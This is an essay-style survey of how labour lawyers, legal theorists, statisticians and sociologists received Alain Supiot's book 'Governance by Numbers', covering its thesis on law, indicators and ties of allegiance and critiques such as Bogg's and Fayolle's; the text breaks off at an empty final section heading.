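# The reception and influence of Alain Supiot's Governance by Numbers

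## The book and its argument

*Governance by Numbers*, a book by the French legal scholar Alain Supiot, examines what happens to law when states and companies steer people by measurable targets. Supiot believes that this is displacing government by law, by which he means rule through general laws that bind everyone, including those who govern. When people can no longer rely on such laws, he argues, they attach themselves to someone strong enough to protect them. The book came out in French in 2015 and in English in 2017. Reviewers' opinions of it divided largely by discipline.

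### From the lectures to the paperbacks

Supiot, born in 1949, is a specialist in labour law. He taught at the University of Nantes and founded an institute for advanced study there. Krever, in *Calling Power to Reason*, describes him as best known for his work on labour rights. In 2012 he took up a chair at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose lectures are open to the public. His subject was the social state (roughly, social security, labour law and public services) under globalisation. After an inaugural lecture in November 2012, he gave the lecture series "From government by laws to governance by numbers" in 2012–13 and "Figures of allegiance" from April to June 2014.

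Fayard published the two series together as Supiot's *La gouvernance par les nombres* (2015), which runs to about 500 pages. Saskia Brown, who had already translated other work of his into English, translated it for Hart Publishing as Supiot's *Governance by numbers* (2017), with the subtitle *The Making of a Legal Model of Allegiance*. Hart issued a paperback in March 2020. Fayard's followed in August as Supiot's *La gouvernance par les nombres* (2020), with a new preface. The library record for the Fayard paperback and the announcement of it in the Collège de France's *Governance by the numbers* (2020) both summarise the argument much as it stood in 2015, and neither presents the preface as a reply to critics.

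### What law is for

The whole argument depends on a view of law that Supiot developed ten years earlier in *Homo Juridicus*. The philosopher Bourdeau (2017), in *un essai original d'analyse juridique*, remarks that Supiot assumes his readers already know it. In this view, law has an "anthropological function" that no human society can do without, whatever policies law also serves. It makes each individual a person in the eyes of others, with an identity and a word that counts, and it gives people who quarrel something to appeal to that belongs to neither side.

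In *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, Supiot explains the point through childhood quarrels. To keep a disagreement from turning into a fist fight, children need a mother or father whose ruling both will accept. Adults also need an impartial third party, and over the centuries they have found it in holy books and in declarations of self-evident truths. The rule always comes from outside the parties' bargaining, which Supiot calls heteronomy, a term from philosophy. It also rests on statements that nobody can prove. The law, for example, treats it as true that human beings are equal in dignity, though they differ biologically and socially.

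Supiot owes much of this to Pierre Legendre, a French historian of law. *Pierre Legendre ou le droit du point de vue de l'anthropologie dogmatique* (Rappin, 2019) presents Legendre as a jurist who looks past the technicalities of law to its anthropological reach, which he traces to the papal reforms of the eleventh century. Supiot credits Legendre with showing that every civilisation has to contain violence by tying power to an origin that both justifies and limits it. Like Legendre, he dates the Western way of doing this to Pope Gregory VII, who claimed to be the living source of law for all Christendom. The Gregorian reform separated law from theology, and later secular states inherited an autonomous legal system.

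To explain how such a system works, Supiot draws on the Roman jurist Ulpian, who distinguished public law, which concerns the state of the commonwealth, from private law, which concerns the interests of individuals. Supiot treats public law as a vertical axis and private law as a horizontal one. People can bargain and calculate along the horizontal axis only because a public authority above them has settled who they are and what they own, and will hold them to their promises.

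### Harmony by calculation

Supiot places this ideal alongside another Western wish, that numbers might settle what people otherwise have to argue about. He traces this wish to Pythagoras, whose followers believed that number orders music, ethics and law as well as the heavens. Aristotle already disagreed, holding that money could measure the worth of goods because law had established it, and that number alone was not enough.

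In *État social et mondialisation*, his summary of the first lecture series, Supiot describes how numbers acquired legal force. Medieval merchants took on a duty to render accounts, and their double-entry bookkeeping became the first modern institution to give figures the standing of legal truth. Nineteenth-century statisticians derived a "normal" from observed facts, and legislators began to write laws around it. Supiot counts social legislation as the first large instance and the eugenic sterilisation laws as another. Mathematicians from Leibniz to Laplace tried to calculate what judges had assessed from experience, such as how far to believe a witness.

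In the twentieth century people tried to organise first the factory and then a whole economy along these lines. Taylorism, the "scientific management" of the engineer Frederick Taylor, made the worker a cog in a clockwork. Soviet planners applied calculation to the whole country. Gosplan, their planning body, appeared on the official chart of the USSR's scientific and technical structures, because in communist doctrine economic decisions were a matter for science, not political contest. Law survived as a means of carrying out the plan. Supiot, borrowing a distinction from the American legal historian Harold Berman, describes this as rule *by* law, whereas the liberal states had at least professed the rule *of* law.

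### Government and governance

Soviet planning was only partly what Supiot calls governance by numbers, the steering of people, firms and states by measurable targets and feedback instead of by common rules. The plan drew its authority from a calculation, but citizens still received it as a set of orders from outside. Supiot associates such orders with government, in which those who govern stand above the governed and limit their freedom. Governance instead starts from that freedom and programmes it. Its norms work from within, like software, because people who calculate their own advantage will do what the programme requires without being ordered to.

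The guiding image has changed accordingly, from the clock to the computer. Supiot traces the change to two books. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), described society, too, as a system whose units adjust to the signals they receive. Four years later the management writer Peter Drucker set out "management by objectives", in which people help to define their own goals, measure how far they fall short and correct themselves. Drucker wrote that the manager then acts as a free man, because he himself has decided that he must act. He also warned against using objectives to dominate people, trying to quantify every objective and pursuing only one. Supiot admires these warnings and thinks that later practice made all three mistakes.

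The result is the programmed worker, who reacts to signals and targets, whereas the Taylorist worker obeyed orders. Supiot closed the first series with an example from Lyon, where in September 2012 a court barred a regional savings bank, the Caisse d'épargne Rhône-Alpes Sud, from continuing to manage its staff by "benchmark". The bank compared each branch with the other branches and each employee with their colleagues, and everyone could follow everyone else's results live on screen. Officially, it set no target. Employees only had to do better than the others, so they could not tell at the end of a day whether they had worked well. The court found that this kept the staff under permanent stress. Supiot also takes the case as a sign that courts can still resist, and he compares such decisions to an immune response. He adds that human beings never let themselves be programmed completely, since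 some fall ill and others learn to game the numbers.

Supiot finds the same arrangement well beyond the workplace. The European budget treaty that took effect in January 2013 sets a goal of balance or surplus, immediately turns it into numerical indicators, and adds a timetable and an evaluation procedure. The slides for the second series, Supiot's *Les figures de l'allégeance* (2024), include a letter of December 2013 in which Mali's government tells the head of the International Monetary Fund that it has met nearly all its indicators for June. In each case, Supiot argues, "objective" in the sense of an aim is confused with "objective" in the sense of unbiased, so that meeting the indicator is treated as achieving the aim.

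### The dethronement of law and the withering of the state

Supiot argues that when calculation supplies the norm, law becomes a mere tool. He blames this dethronement of law on what he calls ultraliberalism more than on liberalism as such. Classical liberals, he says, understood that markets need a legal order which is not itself for sale, whereas their successors treat laws as products competing on a world market of norms. He gives much attention to the law and economics movement, which developed at the University of Chicago and judges legal rules by their efficiency. Bourdeau highlights Supiot's discussion of the "Hand formula", named after the American judge Learned Hand. Judges who apply it decide negligence by calculation, finding a defendant negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause.

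European case law supplies other illustrations. In *Centros* (1999) the Court of Justice held that a member state could not refuse to register a branch of a company whose founders had incorporated it elsewhere in the Union to avoid stricter rules at home. In *Viking* (2007) it held that union action against flags of convenience restricted a shipowner's freedom of establishment, so the union had to justify it. Supiot sees such judgments as reversing the old order, in which private interests operated within limits set by public law, because they require public law to be justified when it restricts private freedoms.

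The withering of the state follows from this reversal. The phrase is Friedrich Engels's, and Supiot enjoys the irony that free-market reformers have taken over a communist prophecy. *État social et mondialisation*, the summary of the second series, describes states handing prisons and dispute resolution to private operators and applying private management methods to what they keep. People come to expect to choose the law that suits them and, in the end, to make their own. Supiot thinks a society cannot last on those terms, because without a common authority that all sides trust, people sort one another into friends and enemies.

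### Ties of allegiance

Supiot says that legal forms lie in layers, and that when the top one gives way, an older one can resurface. He expects the return of what Chinese political philosophy called government by men, as opposed to government by laws. Under government by men, people don't look to a general rule; each person serves the one he depends on and counts on the loyalty of those who depend on him. Supiot expects this rather than the state of emergency described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought the opposition of friend and enemy was the essence of politics.

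Supiot's *Governance by Numbers* (2017) centres on a paradox. Government by law had already made power impersonal, and governance by numbers carries the same ambition to an extreme, yet the outcome is a world of personal dependence. Supiot uses "ties of allegiance" for present-day relations in which a weaker party serves a stronger one in exchange for protection. European feudalism was one version of this arrangement, in which the vassal bound himself to a lord and the lord granted him land in return.

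Supiot's best-known illustration is a pair of diagrams on facing pages of the French edition (pp. 320–321). One shows medieval vassalage as French schoolchildren learn it, and the other shows a chain of subcontracting. In the lecture slides, the chain is from the clothing trade and runs from the lead firm that places the order, through a buying office, to the garment factories, their declared and hidden subcontractors, and finally the dyers, knitters and spinners. The letter R marks the points where child labour, forced labour, fire or pollution may occur, with "Audit?" written beside several of them.

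In law each of these firms is a separate person, so the lead firm can control production without being legally responsible for what happens there. Supiot calls this a firewall. It did little to protect the clothing brands in April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,133 people, because the public blamed them anyway. Within weeks the big retailers had signed an agreement under the auspices of the International Labour Organization. Supiot reads it as a feudal compact, in which the lord watches over the vassal, supports him and answers for him. The suppliers must admit the retailers' inspectors and make the repairs they prescribe. If they refuse, every signatory stops buying from them, which Supiot likens to banishment. The retailers promise to keep buying in Bangladesh, on terms that let the factories pay for safety. A supplier's workers may also take complaints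 directly to the retailer.

Supiot first worked out this pattern in the employment contract. The employee no longer sells a fixed quantity of time but has to stay available and responsive. In exchange, the employer takes on duties beyond paying the wage, such as keeping the employee's skills up to date so that they can find work elsewhere. Supiot denies more than once that this is a return to the Middle Ages. He draws on feudal law for concepts to explain changes that the word "globalisation" leaves unexplained.

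### Limits on law as well as on numbers

The book argues at length against numbers, but its last pages are milder than a reader might expect. *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique*, a review by the French statistician Fayolle (2016), quotes the key passages. "The idolatry of Law can be as disastrous as that of Numbers," Supiot writes (pp. 410–411). He distinguishes between the law a sovereign lays down and the wider body of legal practice around it. Roman jurists did not write the statutes, but they tempered their force through interpretation. Supiot wants legal practice to temper numbers in the same way.

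Supiot proposes applying the adversarial principle, the procedural rule that each side may see and contest what the other uses against it, to numbers that carry normative force, both when experts produce them and when others interpret them (p. 412). His reason, given earlier in the book, is that whoever helps to make such numbers gains immense power if everyone regards the making as a technical matter, closed to debate (p. 240). He accepts that quantification has a good use, provided those who count keep a "sense of measure". That expression goes back to *Homo Juridicus*, where he wrote that the ability to calculate is essential to reason but is not the whole of it. Fayolle reproduces the passage in *« La gouvernance par les nombres » est-elle la fin de l'histoire*.

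## How labour lawyers and legal theorists judged it

Among labour lawyers, Alan Bogg of the University of Bristol made the strongest case for the book, mainly by applying it to problems that Supiot had not discussed. The title of his paper, *Escaping Labor Law's Matrix* (2019), refers to a film in which machines keep people inside a simulated world. Bogg thinks targets and statistics form a similar simulation, and that managers and ministers who rely on them lose touch with the work people do and the politics they take part in.

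Bogg admits that he at first found Supiot's talk of serfs and vassals "rather odd and obscure". He came round to it because it made sense of things labour lawyers already knew about. During the Greek debt crisis, the country's lenders attached conditions to their loans that stripped collective labour rights of their constitutional protection. Labour lawyers were shocked that a debt agreement could do this, but Bogg thinks Supiot's account makes it predictable, since a weaker party serves the one it depends on. Bogg also applies the account to what the American economist David Weil calls the fissured workplace, in which a company parcels out its work to a network of contractors. Lawyers had mostly treated fissuring as an economic process and asked how to make the company at the top liable. If Supiot is right, fissuring is also a form of political organisation that undermines the law, and new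 rules on joint liability will not be enough.

### Recorded hours and the Taylor Review

Bogg values the book most for making him suspicious of laws meant to protect workers. His first example is *CCOO v Deutsche Bank*, a case brought by a Spanish trade union over whether EU law obliges employers to record the hours their staff actually work. Advocate General Pitruzzella advised the Court of Justice that it does, because limits on working time are hard to enforce if nobody measures it. The Court agreed in 2019.

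Bogg at first welcomed the duty to record working hours, but after reading Supiot he began to worry about how employers would measure them. Amazon had patented a wristband that tracks warehouse workers' movements. Bogg wondered whether an employer could cite the duty as a reason for using one, and then go on to measure how intensely people work or how long they spend thinking. The Working Time Directive is supposed to make work more humane, and he fears that the means of enforcing it could make work less humane.

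He raises these points as questions and names no court that has read the duty so broadly. He also says little about why a union would want the record. Without a record, a worker has trouble proving unpaid overtime. A record that both sides can inspect comes close to what Supiot recommends when he applies the adversarial principle to numbers. A wristband whose data only the employer can read would not satisfy that principle.

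Bogg's other example is *Good Work* (2017), the report of Matthew Taylor's review, which the British government commissioned amid public concern about the gig economy and false self-employment. Taylor recommended online tools to help people find out their employment status. Bogg imagines a points system as the next step, with a score for each feature of the job and a threshold for the total. He objects that deciding who has employment rights is a political act, and that such a tool makes it look like a technical one.

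Taylor also wanted a statutory definition, based on control, of an intermediate employment status. Here Bogg draws on Supiot's contrast between the worker who obeys orders and the programmed worker. A test of control relies on outward signs, such as instructions and supervision, and may miss people who push themselves because they have absorbed the targets. The staff of the savings bank in Lyon fit this description. This is the most useful point Bogg takes from the book, because a legislator could act on it.

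His complaint about the faceless line drawings in Taylor's report is weaker, though he connects the drawings with a more serious fault. In 115 pages, Taylor ignored more than a century of cases in which judges had struggled to work out who counts as an employee.

The government's response included a plan for an Industrial Strategy Council to develop metrics for the quality of work. Bogg says such metrics are "utterly destructive" of that quality, yet he then asks that workers' organisations contest and shape them. It is hard to hold both views. The demand for a say in the metrics is easier to defend and closer to Supiot's position.

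### The Court of Justice and the unions

Bogg calls two of his disagreements with Supiot fundamental. One concerns the Court of Justice, which Supiot accuses of a "neoliberal deconstruction of labour law" that has "proved irreversible". Besides *Viking*, Supiot relies on *Laval* (2007), in which Swedish unions had blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company sign their collective agreement. The Court held that the blockade unjustifiably restricted the company's freedom to provide services. In *Europe won over to the "communist market economy"* (2008), Supiot objected that unions could no longer strike to make a foreign company respect local laws and labour agreements in full. In his third case, *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court held that workers could not rely on the right to information and consultation in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against a private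 employer.

Supiot treats the *Viking* and *Laval* judgments as applications of the law and economics doctrine. Bogg finds that too reductive. He agrees that the judgments sacrificed social rights to employers' freedoms, but says that the interests of some workers also conflicted with those of others. In *Laval*, the Latvian builders had an interest in jobs in Sweden, just as Swedish builders had an interest in keeping up their wages.

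He then points to several working-time cases in which Article 31 of the Charter, on fair working conditions, has strengthened workers' rights. In *BECTU* (2001) the Court rejected a British rule that made new workers wait thirteen weeks before they earned any paid leave. In *Bauer* (2018) it held that the heirs of a dead worker could claim payment for leave the worker had not taken, even from a private employer. The Court had refused to allow such a claim against a private employer over the right to information and consultation in *Association de médiation sociale*.

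These cases make the word "irreversible" hard to defend. They weaken Supiot's complaint about unions less, because they mostly concern what an individual worker can claim, whereas *Viking* and *Laval* concern what workers may do together. Bogg concedes that the Court's record on collective rights is "more fraught". Supiot had noticed the same split. Bourdeau cites a passage in which Supiot says that the Court promotes non-discrimination at the expense of collective freedoms, and gives as an example its rejection of the ban on night work for women. Bogg and Supiot may therefore be describing different parts of the same case law.

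Bogg also bases his reading on the view, associated with the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that lawyers should interpret the law in its morally best light. He thinks it would be a mistake to give up on European social law while nationalism is growing. This gives an advocate good reason to argue from *Bauer* in court, but it has no bearing on whether Supiot described the Court's past decisions correctly.

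### "Too categorical"

Bogg also fundamentally disagrees with Supiot about the withering of the state and the dethronement of law. He thinks both processes are real but finds Supiot's account of them "too categorical". He points to Hungary, Poland, Italy and Brexit Britain, where nationalist politicians have reasserted state power. In Britain they did it through ordinary legislation. He cites the Immigration Act 2016 and the Trade Union Act 2016, which treat the illegal migrant and the disruptive trade unionist as enemies of the nation. Wendy Espeland, an American sociologist who studies quantification, also thinks that Supiot overstates the withering of the state.

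Supiot could answer by pointing to his warning that people without a common authority they trust will sort one another into friends and enemies. He could add that Bogg himself describes the new nationalism as a reaction against runaway markets. Mark Freedland, a British labour lawyer who has written with Bogg on populism, goes further in a volume of essays in Supiot's honour. Lamine (2021), in *Concerter les civilisations*, reports that Freedland presents Trumpism and Brexit as products of the "Total Market", Supiot's phrase for a world run entirely on market lines.

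This answer makes the thesis very hard to refute, because a weak state and a domineering state would both count as confirming it. Bogg's examples show that the withering of the state is a poor general description. Governments have handed over some of their functions, such as settling disputes, while becoming more coercive in others, such as policing borders and restricting strikes.

The two British statutes do not count against Supiot's claim that law is being dethroned, though, because he never said that governments would stop making laws. He feared that they would use law purely as an instrument, and a government that legislates against its chosen enemies is doing something very like that.

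On the dethronement of law, Bogg cites two cases in which law restrained someone powerful. In *UNISON* (2017), the UK Supreme Court struck down fees that had priced the most vulnerable workers out of employment tribunals. The judges relied on the common-law right of access to a court, and their evidence included the steep fall in claims after the fees came in, so here a statistic helped to defend a legal principle. In *Heller v Uber* (2019), an Ontario appeal court refused to enforce a clause that required a driver to take any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, under Dutch law, partly because the bargain was unconscionable, meaning that the stronger party had taken unfair advantage of the weaker. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2020.

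Bogg is right that the dethronement is incomplete, because neither court would have had a principle to appeal to if law had become only a tool. But Supiot also expects courts to resist, and Bogg's review includes a case that went the other way. In *Epic Systems v Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court upheld arbitration clauses that stop employees from bringing claims as a group. A country-by-country count of such cases would be better evidence than either man's examples. Bogg seems to have something like this in mind when he calls the book "the beginning of a research project, rather than its culmination". He recalls that labour lawyers were once too quick to announce the death of the standard employment relationship, and that later research gave a more measured picture.

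### The Glasgow workshop

In October 2018 Supiot gave a lecture at the University of Glasgow, and scholars then discussed the book with him at a workshop. The University of Glasgow Legal Theory Research Group's *8th Annual Jurisprudence Lecture* summarises their papers, two of which dealt with automation. Samuel Jubé, from the institute Supiot founded in Nantes, largely extended Supiot's argument. He traced accounting from sacrificial rites in ancient Mesopotamia to today's international standards, written by unelected committees of accountants and economists. In his essay for the volume in Supiot's honour, Jubé concludes that lawyers should develop an independent law of accounting, so that citizens have some control over the accountants.

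Poul Kjaer, of Copenhagen Business School, was more critical. He discussed Supiot's comparison of the European Union with the Soviet Union and gave a history in which the nation state and transnational governance developed together. If he is right, it is too simple to say that governance came later and eroded the state. Kjaer also warned that nobody can get rid of governance by numbers without replacing it or changing the conditions that made people think they needed it.

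This is a fair criticism of any reader who takes the book as a call to abandon the indicators. States that share a currency need some way of checking one another's budgets, and anyone who objects to the budget treaty has to suggest an alternative. Supiot's proposal to let people contest the numbers partly answers the criticism, because it would keep the indicators but no longer leave them to experts alone.

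Kerry Rittich, of the University of Toronto, noted that Supiot writes mainly from the civil-law tradition and about public law. She discussed how private law works in common-law countries, and asked the participants to look at the middle ground between government by law and governance by objectives, where calculation and judgement mix every day. The Hand formula, for example, looks like pure arithmetic, but a judge who applies it still has to decide which losses count and how likely the accident was.

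Rittich warned that critics who overlook this middle ground may end up repeating the legal formalists' claim that law is neutral and apolitical. Law has helped bring about the changes that Supiot deplores. His own example of the clothing trade supports her point, since company law shields the lead firm.

Toni Marzal, who had recently joined the Glasgow law school, defended the book on different grounds. Legal scholars, he said, feel stuck between a positivism that only describes the rules and the view that law is nothing but politics and power, both of which he finds demoralising. He argued that Supiot's work, though it can seem pessimistic, restores some of their self-esteem by showing that they can still say something meaningful about law and build new accounts of it as well as take old ones apart. That may explain why lawyers enjoy the book, but his defence does not answer Kjaer or Rittich,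 who asked whether Supiot's account is accurate.

Supiot's own response came closer to answering Rittich. He took from Kafka an image of the lawyer with one foot in society as it is and the other in society's dreams or, at present, its nightmares. He said legislators banned discrimination long before societies managed to end it. Someone who sees law this way is unlikely to regard it as neutral.

### Nostalgia for what?

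Even Bogg, who admires the book, calls it an elegy for the lost meaning of work and law. Readers who suspect Supiot of nostalgia could think he misses the feudal order, a law that stands above politics, or the post-war welfare state.

Bourdeau raises and rejects the suspicion that Supiot is looking back to feudalism, which comes from the facing diagrams of vassalage and subcontracting. He says that Supiot is interested in the present and what may come of it, and that most of his examples are recent. They include the coalition that George W. Bush assembled in 2003 to get round international institutions, and the compliance programmes that the United States imposed on multinationals after they broke its embargoes. Bourdeau reads the new ties of allegiance as society's defensive reaction to the dead ends of governance by numbers.

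He does complain that Supiot should have defined allegiance more precisely, which is a better objection than nostalgia. A wartime coalition and a chain of clothing suppliers have little in common except that each contains a stronger and a weaker party, and applying the word to so many different cases makes it less useful for explaining any of them. The book's closing proposals show that Supiot does not long for the return of lords, because he wants the state to guarantee that national solidarity connects with the solidarity people build within these networks.

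Rittich's warning about formalism is harder to dismiss, and Krever, in *¿Llamar a la razón al poder?*, had already made a similar criticism of *Homo Juridicus*. He noticed that Supiot writes as if law stepped in to make industrial work bearable. In fact workers won those protections through long struggles with employers, in and out of court, and had the balance of forces been different, the law might have entrenched injustice instead. Krever also doubted that legal interpretation gives all voices equal weight, since not everyone can afford to be heard.

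Supiot does reject formalism explicitly. In *Grandeur and Misery of the Social State*, he criticises the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen for treating law as a purely formal system, cut off from the values behind it and from the society it regulates. Nor does he portray law as neutral. In the same lecture he describes Kafka's years at a workers' accident insurance institute in Prague, where officials looked for ways to avoid paying injured men. He says that society calculated compensation as narrowly as it could, because the weak had resigned themselves to the strong.

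Simon Deakin, a labour lawyer at Cambridge, offers the best general defence in his essay for the volume in Supiot's honour. He argues that law is neither cut off from society nor a mere reflection of it. For example, some legal categories made it possible to destroy the environment, and lawyers can still change them. This argument answers the charge that Supiot treats law as neutral, but it does not resolve Krever's doubt about unequal voices. Supiot shares that doubt to some extent. He quotes Aristotle's remark that the weak always ask for justice while the strong care nothing for it, but he says less about how to make the strong listen.

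Krever, again writing about *Homo Juridicus*, accuses Supiot of nostalgia for the post-war welfare state, a charge neither Bogg nor Bourdeau makes. He thinks Supiot still sees the social-democratic welfare state as the high point of law's humanising influence. Krever objects that its labour laws were at best palliative, because they gave workers some protection in exchange for their dependence on the employer and left the inequality between the two sides in place. In his view, wage labour was exploitative well before the new forms of subjugation that Supiot identifies.

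Supiot replies directly in his inaugural lecture, where he calls the social state "simply one moment in the long history of human solidarities", none of them definitive or guaranteed. His proposals for reform are consistent with this view. In 1999 he led a group of experts whose report to the European Commission, *Au-delà de l'emploi*, proposed attaching social protection to a person's occupational status over a lifetime rather than to each particular job. Adrián Goldin, an Argentine labour lawyer, has since taken up the idea as a response to platform work and other irregular employment. An enlarged 2016 edition of the report, listed in Supiot's *Publications* (2026), adds a text on how to carry out a real reform of labour law. According to the Green European Journal, his 2018 proposal for a new labour code would protect workers while creating autonomy in how work is organised and designed.

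The post-war settlement gave employees security and left the organisation of work to the employer. Supiot wants to reopen the question of who organises work, so the charge of nostalgia is weak on this point. Krever finds Supiot's remedies in *Homo Juridicus* a little utopian, and asks how anyone could achieve them when wealth and power are so concentrated.

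## How statisticians and sociologists of quantification judged it

French statisticians complained that Supiot misdescribes their work, a more basic objection than the lawyers raised. Fayolle gave the fullest reply in June 2016, when he presented a longer version of his review at a conference for the seventieth anniversary of INSEE, the French national statistics institute. He dislikes management by indicator almost as much as Supiot does, but he thinks Supiot blames it for too much and confuses it with ordinary statistics.

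### One cause for everything

Fayolle accepts that Supiot's examples show real problems. But he objects that Supiot attributes them all to governance by numbers, which makes the thesis look "mono-causal" and hides the conflicts within societies. Some employers treat their staff as programmable, but companies and public bodies have also had to take account of what employees want and let them develop their own skills.

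Fayolle makes a similar point about health care, where he attributes two disputes to politics. Americans have never agreed to treat compulsory health insurance as a matter of course, and in 2016 the French were still arguing over whether patients should have to pay the doctor first and claim the money back. He thinks that when legislators cannot settle such conflicts, technocrats respond with programmes and targets. Governance by numbers would then be partly a result of the crisis that Supiot says it causes.

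Fayolle also notes that Supiot moves very quickly from Soviet planning to the present-day market. In the decades between, Western governments built up national accounts and the welfare state, and several, including France's, drew up economic plans with quantified projections. Fayolle calls this a form of governance by numbers that was both technocratic and enlightened, though he admits that its figures left out environmental damage.

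These decades are the best evidence for the single-cause objection, because social law and official statistics grew together. Supiot partly concedes this when he writes that quantification advanced alongside the project of a uniform and universal law (p. 153). Compulsory social insurance depends on the law of large numbers. An insurer with millions of members can't predict who will fall ill next year, but it can predict roughly how many will and set contributions to match.

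Supiot could answer that the post-war planners informed legislators but did not programme them. The distinction is reasonable, but it implies that the harm comes from one way of using numbers, and the book often makes a broader claim.

### What Supiot would let statisticians count

Fayolle also complains that Supiot treats very different techniques as one thing. A census is meant to count everybody. A sample survey uses answers from a few thousand people to estimate figures for the whole population, with a margin of error based on probability theory. An econometric model estimates how much one thing, such as education, affects another, such as pay, and it depends on assumptions that other researchers can dispute.

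Supiot would allow social scientists only the first of these. He writes that quantification is legitimate only if it keeps to "what can be exactly counted" and never derives general laws from partial measurements of dissimilar facts (p. 155). Fayolle compares this to banning abstract painting on the grounds that only figurative painting has any relation to reality. He says Supiot ignores how fiercely statisticians and econometricians argue among themselves about what their measurements show.

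He is right, and the rule would have odd results. It would exclude INSEE's unemployment estimate, which comes from a sample survey, but allow a count of people registered at job centres, which a government can lower by changing the conditions for registering.

Fayolle's account of Soviet statistics is also evidence against the rule. He worked at Eurostat, the European statistical office, in 1990–91 and then helped with its missions to central and eastern Europe. Soviet planners had wanted every enterprise to report everything, continuously, and this ideal of a complete count held back sample surveys. Since the figures decided whether an enterprise had fulfilled the plan, managers and officials bargained over them. By the early 1990s the statistical profession in these countries was discredited. Fayolle concludes that the regimes had enslaved statistics as much as law.

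Supiot also fears that people will treat what is statistically normal as a rule to follow. Fayolle replies that statisticians care as much about how widely people differ as about the average, and that a majority does not establish a rule. Most religious people in France may be Christian, but that finding does not override the country's secular laws.

The dispute over procedure matters more because Supiot's own remedy depends on it. He says statisticians classify people and things "in the shadow", without procedural rules like those that bind a court (p. 140). Fayolle answers that French and European law protects the professional independence of official statisticians. In France they also discuss their definitions with outsiders on a national council, the Conseil national de l'information statistique. He admits this opening-up is far from finished.

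His answer works for INSEE, but it doesn't help the staff of the savings bank in Lyon, who had no council where they could question the benchmark. So Supiot is wrong about the best official statistics but largely right about the figures managers produce for their own use.

Fayolle agrees with Supiot on many points. He accepts "without reluctance" Supiot's warning about the power of those who make numbers and his proposal to apply the adversarial principle to them. He thinks indicators that become ends in themselves impoverish public policy, and he doubts that the European Union helped national accounting by turning its aggregates into tests of budgetary discipline.

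He also mentions a statistical project that ought to please Supiot. European statisticians have begun to look behind the separate legal personalities of companies in a group, so that business statistics reflect who really controls whom. They are revealing ties of allegiance that company law hides.

### Espeland and the law schools

Supiot knew the sociology of quantification, which studies how numbers are made, who makes them and what they do in society. Mennicken and Salais, in *The New Politics of Numbers* (2022), recall that he proposed a workshop in Berlin in April 2014, while he directed the Nantes institute. It brought together scholars the institute had chosen and a group convened by Wendy Espeland. A reviewer in the Spanish methodology journal *Empiria* wrote in 2016 that others had already described the rise of social mathematics well, and that Supiot added the legal analysis.

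In her 2020 review, Espeland calls the book "sweeping" and means this as praise, but she asks for concrete cases of how metrics change what people do. Her research with Michael Sauder on American law school rankings provides one. As Mennicken and Salais summarise it, the rankings led schools to game the figures in new ways, redefine jobs and move resources. Some schools, for instance, shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores because those scores counted in the ranking.

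The deans behaved much like Supiot's programmed worker. The magazine that published the rankings had no authority over them, yet they reorganised their schools around its formula. The case supports Supiot's account of how numbers steer people, but not his claim that ties of allegiance follow, because the magazine offers the schools no protection and they owe it no service. He needs separate evidence for those ties, such as the agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh.

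In her foreword to Mennicken and Salais's volume, Espeland adds that numbers can constrain the powerful. Her example is Magna Carta, which required one measure of wine, one of ale and one of corn throughout the kingdom, so that nobody could cheat common people with arbitrary measures. Supiot could easily accept this example, since the law fixes the measure.

### Desrosières and the forms of the state

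Supiot draws openly on Alain Desrosières, an INSEE statistician who became the leading French historian of his profession and died in February 2013. Fayolle says that Supiot expands and systematises a critique of governance by numbers that Desrosières began in his last books. Thomas Amossé, a public statistician who took part in the Berlin workshop, wrote a 2016 essay on the two men's work and the intertwined history of law and statistics.

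Desrosières's central idea is that to quantify is "convenir puis mesurer", to agree and then to measure. Before anyone can count the unemployed or managers, people have to agree on who belongs in each category. Such an agreement is a statistical convention, and his colleague Thévenot insists that without one, no measurement can treat two cases as equivalent.

Desrosières and Thévenot learned this in practice between 1978 and 1981, when they helped revise the official French classification of occupations. *Alain Desrosières and the Parisian Flock* (Didier 2016) describes how they found traces of old social conflicts in it. The line between employers and employees dated from the nineteenth century, and the ranking by qualification from the 1930s. The two men moved artists and clergy from "others" into the same broad group as managers because of their education, despite their modest incomes.

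The economist Robert Salais, who also came from INSEE, cited Supiot's earlier work in a 2012 article for identifying a new subjection of people to standardisation, and reviewed *Governance by Numbers* in *Gouvernance, quantification et droit* (2016). He gives another example in *Quantification and objectivity* (Salais, 2016), where he explains that around 1900 French women who did paid work at home saw a spell without orders as a normal part of the year. They did not report it as unemployment in the census, so they were not counted as unemployed. From the 1970s more women who wanted a job registered at employment offices, and the official unemployment total rose without any fall in employment.

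Supiot takes from this work the point that somebody has always decided what to count together. He draws a darker conclusion from it, that statistical statements are not subject to the self-questioning built into language and so acquire a special dogmatic power (p. 141). Desrosières, who spent years revising such statements inside the institute that issued them, saw a convention as something people had made and could reconsider.

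The two men also tell the history differently. Supiot follows a single wish for harmony by calculation from Pythagoras to the present, and Fayolle finds "a certain teleological determinism" in the way each early use of numbers foreshadows the next. Desrosières connects kinds of statistics with kinds of state. In Fayolle's summary, there are five:

- The engineering state uses figures to administer people and things.
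- The liberal state observes trade and prices in order to keep them free.
- The welfare state measures work so that it can protect workers.
- The Keynesian state uses national accounts to steer the economy.
- The neoliberal state uses indicators to create incentives.

These layers overlap, and present-day statistical systems contain all of them. According to the French online review La Vie des idées (2014), Desrosières thought the neoliberal layer was new because its benchmarks and league tables act directly on the people they measure, whereas earlier statistics affected people only through policy for society as a whole.

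The sociologist Chappe (2021), in *Au-delà de l'égalité négociée*, prefers Desrosières's non-linear history and calls Supiot's view of law and numbers "agonistic", meaning that Supiot sees them as opponents. This is slightly unfair, since Supiot announced his first lecture series as a study of their "complex relationship", but the book does leave readers with the impression that they are opponents.

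If Supiot is right, law should weaken wherever people give figures more authority, whoever is in power. Desrosières's history suggests instead that the outcome depends on the state, so a government that again set out to protect workers would need different statistics and use them differently. The post-war decades fit Desrosières's account better. The two accounts lead to largely the same expectations for the years since about 1980, which helps explain why Supiot could adopt so much of Desrosières's critique.

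### Porter and the distrusted official

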